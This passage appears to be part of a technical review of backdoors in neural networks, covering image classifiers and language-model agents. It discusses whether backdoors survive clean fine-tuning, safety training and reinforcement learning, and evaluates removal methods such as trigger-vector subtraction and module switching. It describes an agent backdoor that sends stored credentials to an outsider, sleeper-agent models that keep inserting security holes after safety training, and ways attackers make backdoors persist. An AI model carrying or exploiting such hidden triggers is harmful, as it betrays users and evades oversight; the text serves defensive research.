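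Surprisingly, a backdoor learned from fewer examples can be harder to remove. Min and colleagues explain this by the network's final features. In a two-dimensional map of these features for one attack, triggered images formed a separate cluster when 10% of the training data was poisoned, but lay among the clean images of the target class when 1% was. If a triggered cat has the same final features as an airplane, the last layer cannot label both correctly. If triggered images form a separate cluster, the last layer can relabel them without changing how it labels airplanes.

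Min and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean low separability of activations in one layer, but clusters can be separate without being perpendicular. ResNet-18's final features are never negative, so two clusters are perpendicular only if they use entirely different units. Clean training can therefore disturb a backdoor even when its cluster is clearly visible. Their result is thus consistent with the zero-gradient argument, and suggests that the backdoors planted with a lot of poison did not meet its condition.

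The map is weak evidence, since it covers a single attack and such maps can distort distances. The last row of the table is more convincing. With a new, fixed last layer, the network has to relearn its features for clean images to fit that layer, and nothing in the clean data makes the features of triggered images shift with them. Min and colleagues based a method on this, called feature shift tuning, which starts from a random last layer and penalizes any similarity to the old one. They report that it works consistently, even with only 50 clean images.

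### Biases that outlast the original task

A model adapted to a new task may keep a shortcut it learned earlier, since the new data seldom contain the feature that triggers it. Salman and colleagues call this bias transfer. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes. They left the labels unchanged, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered collection, and then adapted the model to clean data sets of cars, flowers, food and other subjects.

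The attacked class no longer exists in the new task, so Salman and colleagues count an attack as successful if adding the square makes the model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. The resulting success rates can't be compared directly with the others here. As a baseline, the researchers adapt a clean ImageNet model in the same way.

When the researchers froze the old layers and trained only a new last layer, the models that came from the poisoned source were consistently more sensitive to the square. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. However, when they tested other network designs, all except ResNet-18 were more robust once all the layers could change. Whether the effect persists after full fine-tuning may therefore depend partly on the network design.

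They also placed the square on images of every class in the new data, so that it no longer predicted the class. In the two-input network, this corresponds to letting $t$ vary on clean data, so training can now reduce the response to it. Retraining on these images removed the bias when the whole network could change, but not when the old layers were frozen. The square still altered the features from the frozen layers, and a new last layer could not fully cancel that effect.

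Shortcuts that nobody planted behave in much the same way. In one experiment, the source data contained people next to dogs but never next to cats. After fine-tuning on photographs of cats and dogs without people, the model was still biased towards predicting "dog" when a person was present. A model that had learned to associate men with old faces kept the association after fine-tuning only on women, half of them young and half old. Ordinary ImageNet models, trained without any manipulation, passed on their sensitivity to tennis balls. Pasting a tennis ball onto CIFAR-10 images shifted a fine-tuned model's predictions towards certain classes but had little effect on a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

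When the square appeared more often in Salman and colleagues' source data, the source model became more sensitive to it, but the amount of bias that transferred didn't clearly change. Min and colleagues, in contrast, found that the poisoning share had a strong effect. But Salman and colleagues gave the model a new task and a new last layer, so they measured whether the trigger still disturbs the features rather than whether its link to a particular label survives.

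### Learning rates and linear paths

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, examined how far clean fine-tuning moves a model that relies on a shortcut. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with a position that revealed the class, and trained networks in which between 60% and 90% of the images had such a box. Then they fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. Their tests separate what the model does with the box from what it does with the picture:

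| Images with a box in original training, method | No box | Correct box | Box in random position | Correct box, random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60%, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 90%, small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90%, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| 60%, connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

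A model that ignored the box would do equally well on the first three tests and score about 10% on the last, where only the box indicates the label. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the networks could classify images without a box fairly well, but when a box was present, they predicted the label it indicated and largely ignored the picture. Ordinary clean accuracy, in the first column, does not reveal this reliance on the box.

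At the medium learning rate, the shortcut lost more influence when it had been more common in the original training data. A model trained with boxes on 90% of its images had learned less about the pictures, so it had more left to learn from clean fine-tuning, which probably changed it more. The same reasoning might help explain why Min and colleagues could remove backdoors planted with a lot of poisoned data. But the pattern did not recur on Lubana and colleagues' two other data sets, so it can't be a general rule.

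Lubana and colleagues compare two models by mixing the models' weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. The models are linearly connected if the loss has no hump between them. Networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates usually stayed linearly connected to the original network on images with boxes, and they responded similarly to the altered images. Large learning rates produced a hump, and the resulting networks no longer relied on the box. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models are not linearly connected even after their hidden units are reordered to match, they must use different input features.

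A large learning rate can destroy useful things the model had learned, so that fine-tuning needs almost as much data as training from scratch. The last row of the table shows the paper's alternative, which deliberately creates a hump between the old and new models and also pulls the average features of images with and without the box together. It works far better on these images, but it requires examples that contain the shortcut, which someone who suspects an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

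Fine-tuning with a small learning rate broke the connection between the box and the label in only one case, when the box had predicted the label perfectly in training. The network had then learned nothing about the pictures, and since the clean data had no box, it had to learn something new to fit them. An attacker who wants good accuracy on clean data has to avoid this situation.

### Clean fine-tuning of language models

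Recent results for language models agree only in part with the older work on images. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that work as programming agents. A comment in a code file triggered the backdoor, which made the agent issue a command that sends stored credentials to an outsider. The researchers then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer would, first with 3,000 updates on recordings of successful tasks, and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task.

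Two of their measurements test the zero-gradient argument. With $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's output, $g_b$ for its gradient and $g_c$ for the gradient of the clean loss, the compatibility is $C = g_b^\top g_c / \|g_b\|$. Like the angle between the gradients, it shows whether a step of clean training opposes the backdoor (negative), misses it (zero) or supports it (positive). The strength $S$ is the negative logarithm of $\mathcal{L}_b$ (plus a tiny constant), so each additional unit means a loss about 2.7 times smaller. All three models started with an attack success rate of 100%:

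| Model size | Strength $S$ | Compatibility $C$ | Attack success after clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |

The clean gradient opposed the backdoor in all three models, so the two-input network is too simple to account for this result. The model with the strongest and least opposed backdoor also kept the most of it, but three models are too few to establish a trend. $C$ can't be converted to an angle without knowing the length of the clean gradient.

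Zhan and colleagues also compared many versions of one backdoored model. Among versions with $C$ between −0.009 and 0.008, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. An almost neutral gradient at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive, because the gradient can change over thousands of updates. A strong backdoor can weaken more before its output changes. Among versions of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept more of the backdoor.

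This suggests that either prediction can hold, depending on whether clean training pushes the shared weights toward or away from what the backdoor needs. Entanglement alone doesn't determine the outcome. The backdoor should fade fastest when the two tasks push these weights in opposite directions and persist best when they push in the same direction. A backdoor that is perfectly separate from the clean task should fall somewhere in between.

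The extreme cases fit this account. Two versions of the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent also produced the malicious command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs. Clean training penalizes all of those outputs, and attack success fell to 0% within the first pass through the data. By contrast, a version that Zhan and colleagues designed to be stronger and slightly compatible with clean training still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary backdoors fade over repeated fine-tuning, while backdoors aligned with the gradients of clean tasks keep more than 99% of their effect.

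The agents are not typical of backdoored models, because planting the backdoor badly damaged the largest one. Its success rate on a set of programming tasks fell from 34% to 7%, which a developer would surely notice. Clean fine-tuning of a less damaged model might change the weights less and leave more of the backdoor in place.

Over longer training, the decline can continue almost to zero. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that learned to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered attack success to nearly 0% after 100,000 examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Further pretraining on clean text weakened this backdoor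 slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed over the training batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

### Safety training and reinforcement learning

Safety training differs from other clean fine-tuning because it may penalize the output that a backdoor produces. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early, well-known test of this. As Zhan and colleagues summarize it, models with a backdoor that inserted security holes into code kept doing so after reinforcement learning aimed at making them helpful, honest and harmless. Backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, and supervised safety training was more effective against them than the other methods.

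*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted backdoors during pretraining by poisoning 0.1% of the data. Three kinds survived later chatbot training. They made the model produce gibberish, reveal the contents of its prompt, or shift its stated beliefs. A fourth kind, which made the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. Safety training teaches the model to refuse such requests, so it directly counters this backdoor's behavior, whereas ordinary chatbot data contain little that would correct the other three.

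Another experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* comes closer to isolating this effect. The backdoor made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German when a trigger was present. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, which contain no trigger but do penalize German output. Attack success fell substantially with 50 to 100 of these examples, and was below 30% by 100. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples brought it close to 0%. This is very little data compared with the 100,000 harmless examples in the Llama experiment, although the models and backdoors also differed.

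The researchers suggest that the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo was easy to remove because the fine-tuning service probably used LoRA, and so stored it in a relatively small number of weights. But using LoRA doesn't imply this, because a LoRA backdoor can still be spread over many weights. The backdoor may have been easy to remove because it was confined to a few directions.

Training on preferences can have a similar effect. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning by poisoning a small share of the examples that teach refusal, then applied clean DPO with data about harmless behaviour, which opposed the attacker's output. Afterwards, a reward model's scores for responses with and without the trigger overlapped in models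 of three sizes, and the paper concludes that DPO had deactivated the backdoor. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) used DPO data about a different skill from the one the attack targeted. After DPO with 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, a targeted poisoning attack on a small reasoning model still succeeded more than 50% of the time, and the training also lowered the model's benchmark scores.

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks has no such target, and it left attack success almost unchanged in the agents of Zhan and colleagues. They report that *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found the same for agents that use websites and other tools. However, the agents went through only 150 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 3,000 supervised updates, so it is too early to conclude that reinforcement learning weakens backdoors less than supervised fine-tuning does.

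Zhan and colleagues also stress that reinforcement learning sometimes raised attack success. When they put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That is a difference of six cases out of 100, and two other agents in the same test showed no rise. It is unclear whether the increase would recur.

### Gone or only silent

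An attack success rate near zero can mean that the network no longer responds to the trigger, or that it still responds but not strongly enough to change the output. Briefly retraining the model on a few triggered examples with the attacker's label can distinguish the two cases. If the backdoor returns much faster than a model that never had it would learn it, some of it remained after the retraining on clean data.

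Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied this test to image classifiers after several defences had reduced attack success to low levels. They retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images, including a small number with the trigger. The backdoor came back quickly in every case. Attack success recovered by about 82% on average after adversarial neuron pruning, the method of Wu and Wang, and by about 85% after feature shift tuning, which the same group had proposed a year earlier. Clean networks retrained in the same way kept a low attack success rate. In other experiments, small changes to the triggered images revived much of the backdoor without changing the weights.

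Fine-tuning a network on images with the real trigger and their correct labels did pass the test. When Min and colleagues tried it, attack success averaged 1.3% before the test's retraining and 2.2% after it. The example with two inputs shows why this method is different. When the data include $t = 3$ with the correct label, the gradient on both altered weights is large and points towards removal. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so the method is mainly useful as a standard of comparison.

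Min and colleagues then mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original, much as Lubana and colleagues had done. For the network trained on the real trigger, attack success stayed low until the original made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other defences, it was already above 20% when the original made up only somewhat more than half. Those defences had changed the weights just enough to stop the attack, and a short retraining could reverse the change.

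This led to a defence that updates the repaired network using gradients computed at a point between it and the backdoored network, where the backdoor is still active. The defender must first reconstruct an approximate trigger from the network. In the main test on CIFAR-10, attack success was 2.2% after the defence and rose to 4.6% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, retraining brought attack success back up to 7.5% on average, and to 14.3% for one attack.

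Clean training can itself affect how easily a model learns a backdoor, so a repaired model's relearning speed should be compared with that of a clean model that has gone through the same fine-tuning. In the Llama experiment, 20 poisoned examples failed to plant a backdoor when they came after a long stretch of harmless fine-tuning, though the same number could succeed at the beginning.

Min and colleagues tested only image classifiers and name language models as future work. We therefore can't tell from the low attack success rates of language models after fine-tuning or DPO how much of the backdoor remains. One could test this in the programming agents by counting how many triggered examples it takes to bring attack success back to 100%, then doing the same for an agent that had the same clean training but never had a backdoor.

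## Removing a backdoor by subtraction or by switching modules

Unlike clean fine-tuning, direct editing doesn't rely on clean data to counteract the backdoor. The drop in clean accuracy after an edit is also evidence of how separable the backdoor was.

### Subtracting the trigger vector

The trigger vector that Abdelraheem and colleagues used to measure weight disentanglement comes from their removal method. Further training on triggered images strengthens the backdoor, so the resulting weight change $\hat\tau_t$ should point in the backdoor's direction. To remove the backdoor, they subtract a scaled copy,

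$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t,$$

and choose $\alpha$ by trying a range of values on a small validation set.

In the two-input network, this works almost perfectly. The backdoored version outputs $s + t$. One small training step on the review with $s = -1$ and $t = 3$ changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. That effect is 3 for each of the two weights that hold the backdoor, and between −1 and 1.5 for the other four. Subtracting a sixth of these effects lowers the two backdoor weights from 0.5 to 0, and the network then outputs $1.07s$. The trigger no longer affects the output, and every clean review keeps its label.

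Subtracting twice as much gives about $1.03s - 0.67t$, so the trigger pushes reviews away from the attacker's label. Attack success is zero in both cases, so a defender can't detect the overshoot by measuring attack success alone.

For the CLIP models with the patch trigger, the averages over four runs were:

| Data set | Clean accuracy, base model | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, repaired | Attack success, before and after |
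|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 99.96%, 0.02% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 91.4%, 1.3% |
| ImageNet | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 93.6%, 2.0% |

The repaired models kept 95% to 96% of the backdoored models' clean accuracy. CLIP scores about 60% on these data sets without fine-tuning, so that share understates how much of the gain from fine-tuning was lost. The subtraction removed 12% of that gain on CIFAR-100, 29% on SUN397 and 44% on ImageNet. For a trigger that slightly warps the image, the losses were smaller, at 4%, 11% and 23%.

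Suppressing the attacker's label on every image could explain at most one point of the 3.2-point accuracy loss on CIFAR-100, so the vector must also change weights that the model uses for other classes. The backdoor may not depend on those weights, because fine-tuning on 2,000 images with a single label teaches a model other things besides the trigger, and the subtraction reverses those too. The measured loss is therefore an upper limit on how much accuracy must be lost to remove the backdoor, and a better estimate of the trigger's direction might reduce the loss.

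How well subtraction works also depends on the network. In ConvNeXt, subtracting the patch's vector on SUN397 lowered clean accuracy from 77.0% to 67.5%, and the attack still succeeded 5.1% of the time.

An alternative to subtraction is gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the attacker's label on the same triggered images. With a known trigger, one or two epochs of ascent could match subtraction, but clean accuracy often fell sharply with further training. Subtraction changes the weights along a single line, while each step of ascent can go in a new direction, including directions unrelated to the backdoor once it has been removed.

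### Vectors from another data set

A trigger vector computed on one data set can remove a backdoor from a model trained on another. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from backdoored ImageNet models and subtracted them from CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models that had the same trigger. On CIFAR-100, where the target class was also the same ("orange"), the patch's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.02%, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. On SUN397, where the target class was different ("river"), the success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

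The SUN397 result is more informative because the ImageNet vector had never linked the patch to rivers. Subtracting it probably weakened the two models' shared detection of the patch, so the patch no longer triggered the attacker's label. Pawlak and colleagues' transfer experiments also showed an effect across target classes, though it was weaker than when the classes matched.

The transferred vector did far more damage when the trigger was faint noise over the whole image. Clean accuracy on SUN397 fell from 74.8% to 62.9%, barely above the base model's, and the attack still succeeded 5% of the time. The model's own vector had removed the same backdoor while lowering clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Given this result, Abdelraheem and colleagues' conclusion that standard backdoors produce consistent, transferable patterns seems too general.

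### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

A defender without triggered examples can try to reconstruct the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, a detection method that searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images nearly the same features. They checked which class the backdoored model assigned to images with this pattern, fine-tuned the model on such images with a caption matching that class, and subtracted the resulting weight change. Because the reconstructed pattern is only a stand-in for the real trigger, they kept increasing $\alpha$ for about ten more steps after the pattern stopped working, unless clean accuracy fell below 90% of its starting value.

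In this experiment, they had backdoored all of CLIP with 500,000 pairs of images and captions, 1,500 of them poisoned. Each cell gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, then attack success:

| Trigger | Backdoored | Subtraction, true trigger | Subtraction, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 61.7%, 84.5% | 59.3%, 0.4% | 60.3%, 0.3% |
| Faint noise | 61.4%, 99.7% | 60.5%, 0.1% | 55.6%, 0.9% |
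| Warping | 61.3%, 93.1% | 60.1%, 0.1% | 56.9%, 0.6% |

Using a reconstruction caused no extra loss of accuracy for the patch, but it reduced accuracy by about five more points for noise and three more for warping. The search is designed to give up some accuracy to be safe, so the poorer estimate may not account for the whole loss.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs left clean accuracy at about 52%. It also reduced performance on tasks unrelated to the attack. In the model with the patch, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 63.8% to 52.4% after clean fine-tuning, but was 63.9% after subtraction with the true trigger. The CIFAR-100 result is better evidence of separability than accuracy on the attacked data set alone.

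Reconstruction can also find a weakness other than the backdoor. When the trigger was a pattern of regular waves, the reconstructed version made both the backdoored model and the original CLIP answer "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues identified the real target, "banana", only by checking which class's score had changed most between the two models. Subtraction then lowered attack success from 99.0% to 5.4%, while accuracy fell by six points. For a patch that attackers had optimised against CLIP, DECREE found no backdoor, although subtraction with the true trigger removed it from a larger CLIP model.

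None of these experiments briefly retrained the model on triggered examples, which brought backdoors back after most of the defences that Min and colleagues tested. A model with an attack success rate of 0.02% may therefore still contain a dormant backdoor.

### Editing through the features

*From Parameters to Feature Space* is much more critical of weight editing. It argues that subtraction does too much damage because defenders struggle to separate the weights a backdoor uses from those that clean tasks need. Its main evidence is the test in which subtracting a known simple trigger's vector lowered a merged CLIP model's clean accuracy by about 21 points.

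Its alternative, the feature-based defence mentioned earlier, is called linear feature path minimization. The repaired model is an average of the merged model and an additional "anti-backdoor" model:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{anti}}.$$

The defender needs the base model and some ordinary labelled photographs (10,000 from ImageNet in the experiments), but no trigger. The method begins by splitting the merged model's final features $z$ into two parts. A matrix $P_s = UU^\top$ projects them onto a few directions, and training chooses these directions so that the last layer $h$ can classify clean images without them but not from them alone:

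$$\min_U \; L\big(h((I - P_s)z),\, y\big) - L\big(h(P_s z),\, y\big).$$

An additional penalty keeps the columns of $U$ perpendicular and of length 1.

Next, the method learns a pattern to add to the images as a substitute for the trigger. The pattern must shift the merged model's features along the chosen directions, to nearly the same place for every image. It must also leave the other features almost unchanged in the base model.

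Finally, the anti-backdoor model learns to give such images their correct labels. With $g$ for the part of the network that computes the features, and $x''$ for an image with the pattern, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{anti}}}\; \max_{\Delta P}\; L\Big(h\big((1-\alpha)\,g(x'';\theta_{\text{merged}}) + \alpha\,g(x'';\theta_{\text{anti}})\big),\, y\Big),$$

where $\Delta P$ is a small change that makes the pattern as harmful as possible. Because of cross-task linearity, training can work on these averaged features and never has to build the averaged model at each step. A variant averages the loss over several values of $\alpha$, to cover the path between the two models.

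The anti-backdoor model is penalized for errors on clean images throughout its training. In subtraction, clean accuracy affects only the choice of $\alpha$, which the defender makes after the direction is fixed.

The paper justifies the split with a lemma. If adding a pattern leaves the repaired model's output unchanged, the shift in its features must be perpendicular to every direction the last layer uses. This condition is the goal for the repaired model, but it can't hold in the backdoored model, where the trigger changes the label. The training objective is to find directions that carry little information about clean labels, which is a weaker and more realistic requirement.

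In the test with six merged tasks, feature path minimization kept 58.7% clean accuracy with 0.5% attack success. The nearest competitor, Min and colleagues' later defence, had 46.7% clean accuracy and 4.4% attack success. When the attacker had used LoRA, the two defences performed similarly, with feature path minimization at 54.5% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success, and Min and colleagues' defence at 52.2% and 3.1%.

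Accuracy fell by less than half a point on CIFAR-100, SUN397 and pets, but by about 10 points on traffic signs and 16 on satellite images. The ImageNet photographs probably represent the last two tasks poorly. The averaging also shrinks the merged model's task vectors by a factor of $1 - \alpha$, which should reduce accuracy most on tasks where the base model is weakest.

### Why the two papers disagree about weight editing

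The two papers subtracted different vectors, which may explain their seemingly contradictory results. Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried their method on a merged CLIP model, against the same kind of attack and with the same six data sets. Using the true trigger, they reduced attack success to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 73.5%. Merging therefore doesn't by itself make subtraction harmful. The vector subtracted in *From Parameters to Feature Space* came from training in which the defender planted a backdoor, so it also included whatever else that training had changed.

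The accuracy losses in that paper support this explanation. Subtracting the defender's vector reduced clean accuracy by 20.8 points against the ordinary attack, 19.6 against the LoRA attack and 18.7 against the attack adapted to the paper's own defence. The adapted attack was meant to entangle clean and triggered features (although its loss function, as printed, would make them less similar). Because the drop in accuracy hardly changed with the attacker's backdoor, it provides very little evidence of how entangled that backdoor is.

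The attack in this test also exploits a weakness in clean models. Its trigger succeeded on 79% of images in a separate, clean model for the target task. Feature path minimization lowered the attack success rate to 0.5%, far below that baseline, so besides removing the backdoor, it made the model resist a pattern that fools clean models. This helps a defender, but it makes the method a poor test of separability.

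So removing a backdoor can be easy with the original trigger, harder with a reconstructed one, and hardest with neither. A fair comparison of the methods would require running both on the same merged model and reporting accuracy for each task, since an average can hide a large loss on satellite images.

### The module-switching theorem

In module switching, the defender takes two models fine-tuned from the same base model, either or both of which may have a backdoor, and builds a new model with some weight matrices from each. The defender doesn't need a trigger or a trigger vector. Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two-layer linear networks.

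Call the two models $i$ and $j$. One switched model takes its first layer from $i$ and its second from $j$, and the other does the reverse. Without the products of two changes, which Li and colleagues drop, their backdoor parts are

$$B^{ij} = W_2\,\Delta W_1^i + \Delta W_2^j\,W_1, \qquad B^{ji} = W_2\,\Delta W_1^j + \Delta W_2^i\,W_1.$$

The theorem concerns "backdoor divergence", the sum of the distances from a model's output to the outputs of $i$ and $j$. It states that the switched models' average divergence is at least as large as the divergence of the weight-averaged model.

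To see why, let

$$p = W_2(\Delta W_1^i - \Delta W_1^j)\,x, \qquad q = (\Delta W_2^i - \Delta W_2^j)\,W_1 x.$$

These are the differences that the first and second layers make to the output. The outputs of $i$ and $j$ differ by $p + q$, and the weight average lies halfway between them, so its divergence is $\|p + q\|$. Each switched model differs from one original only in the first layer and from the other only in the second, so its divergence is $\|p\| + \|q\|$. The theorem then reduces to

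$$\|p + q\| \le \|p\| + \|q\|,$$

which is the triangle inequality. Li and colleagues take from it that the defender should select the more divergent switched model, but by this calculation the two always have the same divergence.

Greater divergence doesn't mean a weaker backdoor either. Adding the two backdoor parts gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(B^{ij} + B^{ji}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(B^i + B^j\big),$$

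and the right-hand side is the backdoor part of the weight average. Any part of the response that one switched model loses therefore turns up in the other.

Networks A and B, which both output $s + t$ but store the response in different layers, are an extreme example. Combining the two altered layers gives a network that outputs $s + 2t$, and combining the two unaltered layers gives one that outputs $s$. For a review with $s = -1$ and $t = 3$, the outputs are 5 and −1. Both are 3 away from the originals' output of 2, so both switched networks have a divergence of 6. The first has twice the original backdoor and the second has none, so a defender needs another measure to choose between them.

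If a backdoor is split evenly between the layers, switching does no better than averaging. Combining the original backdoored network with a clean one gives $s + 0.5t$ either way.

Switching has an advantage over averaging when neither layer's change has any effect alone. For example, averaging network C, which passes $t$ through a spare hidden unit, with a clean network leaves a response of $0.25t$, whereas both switched networks output $s$. Network C's response to $t$ comes entirely from the product $\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1$, which the theorem leaves out. Li and colleagues measured such products for the query and key matrices of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers, and found them below 4% of the other terms. The products may matter more than this figure suggests, because a network with 144 weight matrices has 10,296 pairs of them, and many small terms can add up.

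### Searching for a pattern and selecting a model

Li and colleagues treat six weight matrices in each transformer layer as modules, four in the attention part and two in the MLP. RoBERTa-large therefore has 144 modules, and a switching pattern assigns each to one of the source models.

A score ranks the patterns. A pattern loses points when connected modules in the same layer or in consecutive layers come from the same model. It also loses points when modules connected through the residual stream come from the same model, and this penalty halves with each additional layer of distance. It loses more points if one model supplies more than its share of any type of module, and gains points for each distinct layer arrangement.

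An evolutionary search ran for 2 million generations, randomly altering good patterns and discarding the worst. It took 2.6 hours for two models. The search used no data, so the same pattern can be used for any pair of models with the same architecture. These rules make sense if a backdoor depends on connected modules working together, and therefore on the product terms.

Ablations partly support the rules. Without the rule for consecutive layers, average attack success rose by 10 to 25 points in all three pairs tested. Without the rule for modules in the same layer, it rose in two pairs but fell by 11 points in the third.

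The score is only a rough guide to attack success. Three searches produced patterns with scores between −76.5 and −72.0, and in one test the best-scoring pattern did not reduce attack success the most. Li and colleagues adopted the pattern that scored −75.0, which left 22.0% attack success in that test, while the other two left 23.5% and 30.0%.

Li and colleagues also report that the three patterns agree on only 10 of the 144 modules, and take this as a sign of diversity. Three random patterns would agree on about 36. The score stays the same if the two models swap roles throughout, so a search may return a near mirror image of an earlier pattern. A mirror image produces the same two candidate models, so low agreement is weak evidence of diversity.

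To select a candidate, the method first looks for a suspicious class. It optimizes a random input until a model predicts a given class, then compares that input's final features with those of clean examples from other classes. It flags the class with the largest total distance across the source models and the averaged model. It then selects the candidate whose features on clean examples lie farthest from the artificial features that the averaged model produced for this class. The method used 50 clean examples per class, though 20 were usually enough.

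Over six pairs of backdoored film-review classifiers, the attack success rate averaged 32.4% for the selected candidates, 41.9% for the rejected ones and 40.2% for weight averages. Choosing between the candidates at random would give an average of 37.2%, so switching accounts for about three points of the improvement over weight averaging and selection for about five. The method picked the better candidate in four of the six pairs. The choice mattered most when one model had a rare-word trigger and the other a synonym trigger. In that case the rate was 40.4% for the selected candidate, 72.4% for the rejected one and 62.2% for the weight average, so a wrong choice would have been worse than averaging the weights.

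### Results with two models

Li and colleagues ran the same six combinations of triggers on two other tasks. These are the average attack success rates:

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored models | Weight averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.9% | 98.6% | 40.2% | 32.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 22.1% | 99.0% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| News topics | 1.0% | 99.8% | 50.6% | 43.4% |

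Clean accuracy was within half a point of the averaged models' accuracy. The improvement was modest, and attack success stayed far above the clean level on all three tasks.

When one of the two models is clean, switching replaces half of its modules with those from the backdoored model. With the rare-word trigger on film reviews, the attack success rate was 12.2% after switching, compared with 39.3% after averaging, so the backdoored modules carried little of the backdoor by themselves. For a trigger based on sentence structure in news articles, switching did worse than averaging, at 48.0% compared with 36.4%.

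The advantage also depends on how much training data the attacker poisoned. Across three pairs of film-review models, switching beat averaging by a mean of 15 points when 20% of the data was poisoned and 8 points when 10% was. At 1%, switching was one point worse. Li and colleagues' own results at 1%, the most realistic of the three rates, don't support their claim that the advantage is consistent across poisoning rates.

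With three models that had different backdoors, both methods left an attack success rate of about 14%, so switching is mainly of interest to a defender who has only two models.

### Triggers that several models have in common

Li and colleagues also claim an advantage when several models have the same backdoor. They merged four film-review models, two with each of two backdoors, and measured these average attack success rates:

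| Backdoors | Averaging four models | Switching four models | Switching two models, one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, inserted sentence | 31.9% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| Rare words, synonyms | 62.2% | 55.7% | 40.4% |
| Rare words, sentence structure | 46.4% | 33.3% | 34.1% |

Averaging four models gives exactly the same figures as averaging two, even for each separate trigger. This would happen if the models with the same backdoor were exact copies, since averaging two copies of each model gives the same weights as averaging one of each. Separately trained models would almost certainly have given slightly different figures, so the test probably shows what happens when someone uploads the same model twice.

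Copies could also explain why switching four models did much worse than switching two in the second row. The rules keep modules from the same model apart, but they allow a module to be placed next to one from a copy of its model, which leaves the path between the two intact.

Another experiment used two models with the same rare-word trigger but opposite target labels. After averaging, the trigger succeeded 78.0% of the time for one label and 2.4% for the other. With switching, the rates were 38.7% and 16.0%. The two responses oppose each other here, whereas cooperating attackers would want the same label.

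Neither experiment covers the hardest case for a defender, in which two separately trained models have the same trigger and the same label. In the two-layer calculation, if both models respond with $t$, the responses of the two switched models add up to $2t$, so one can fall below $t$ only if the other rises above it. If both original models split the backdoor evenly between their layers, both switched models respond with $t$, and choosing between them can't weaken the backdoor.

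Switching could still work if the models store the backdoor in different places, as A and B do, or if the backdoor depends on paths that the switching pattern breaks. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same harmless trigger and label, using different random seeds. If both candidates still responded to the trigger, the defence would not protect against this form of collusion.
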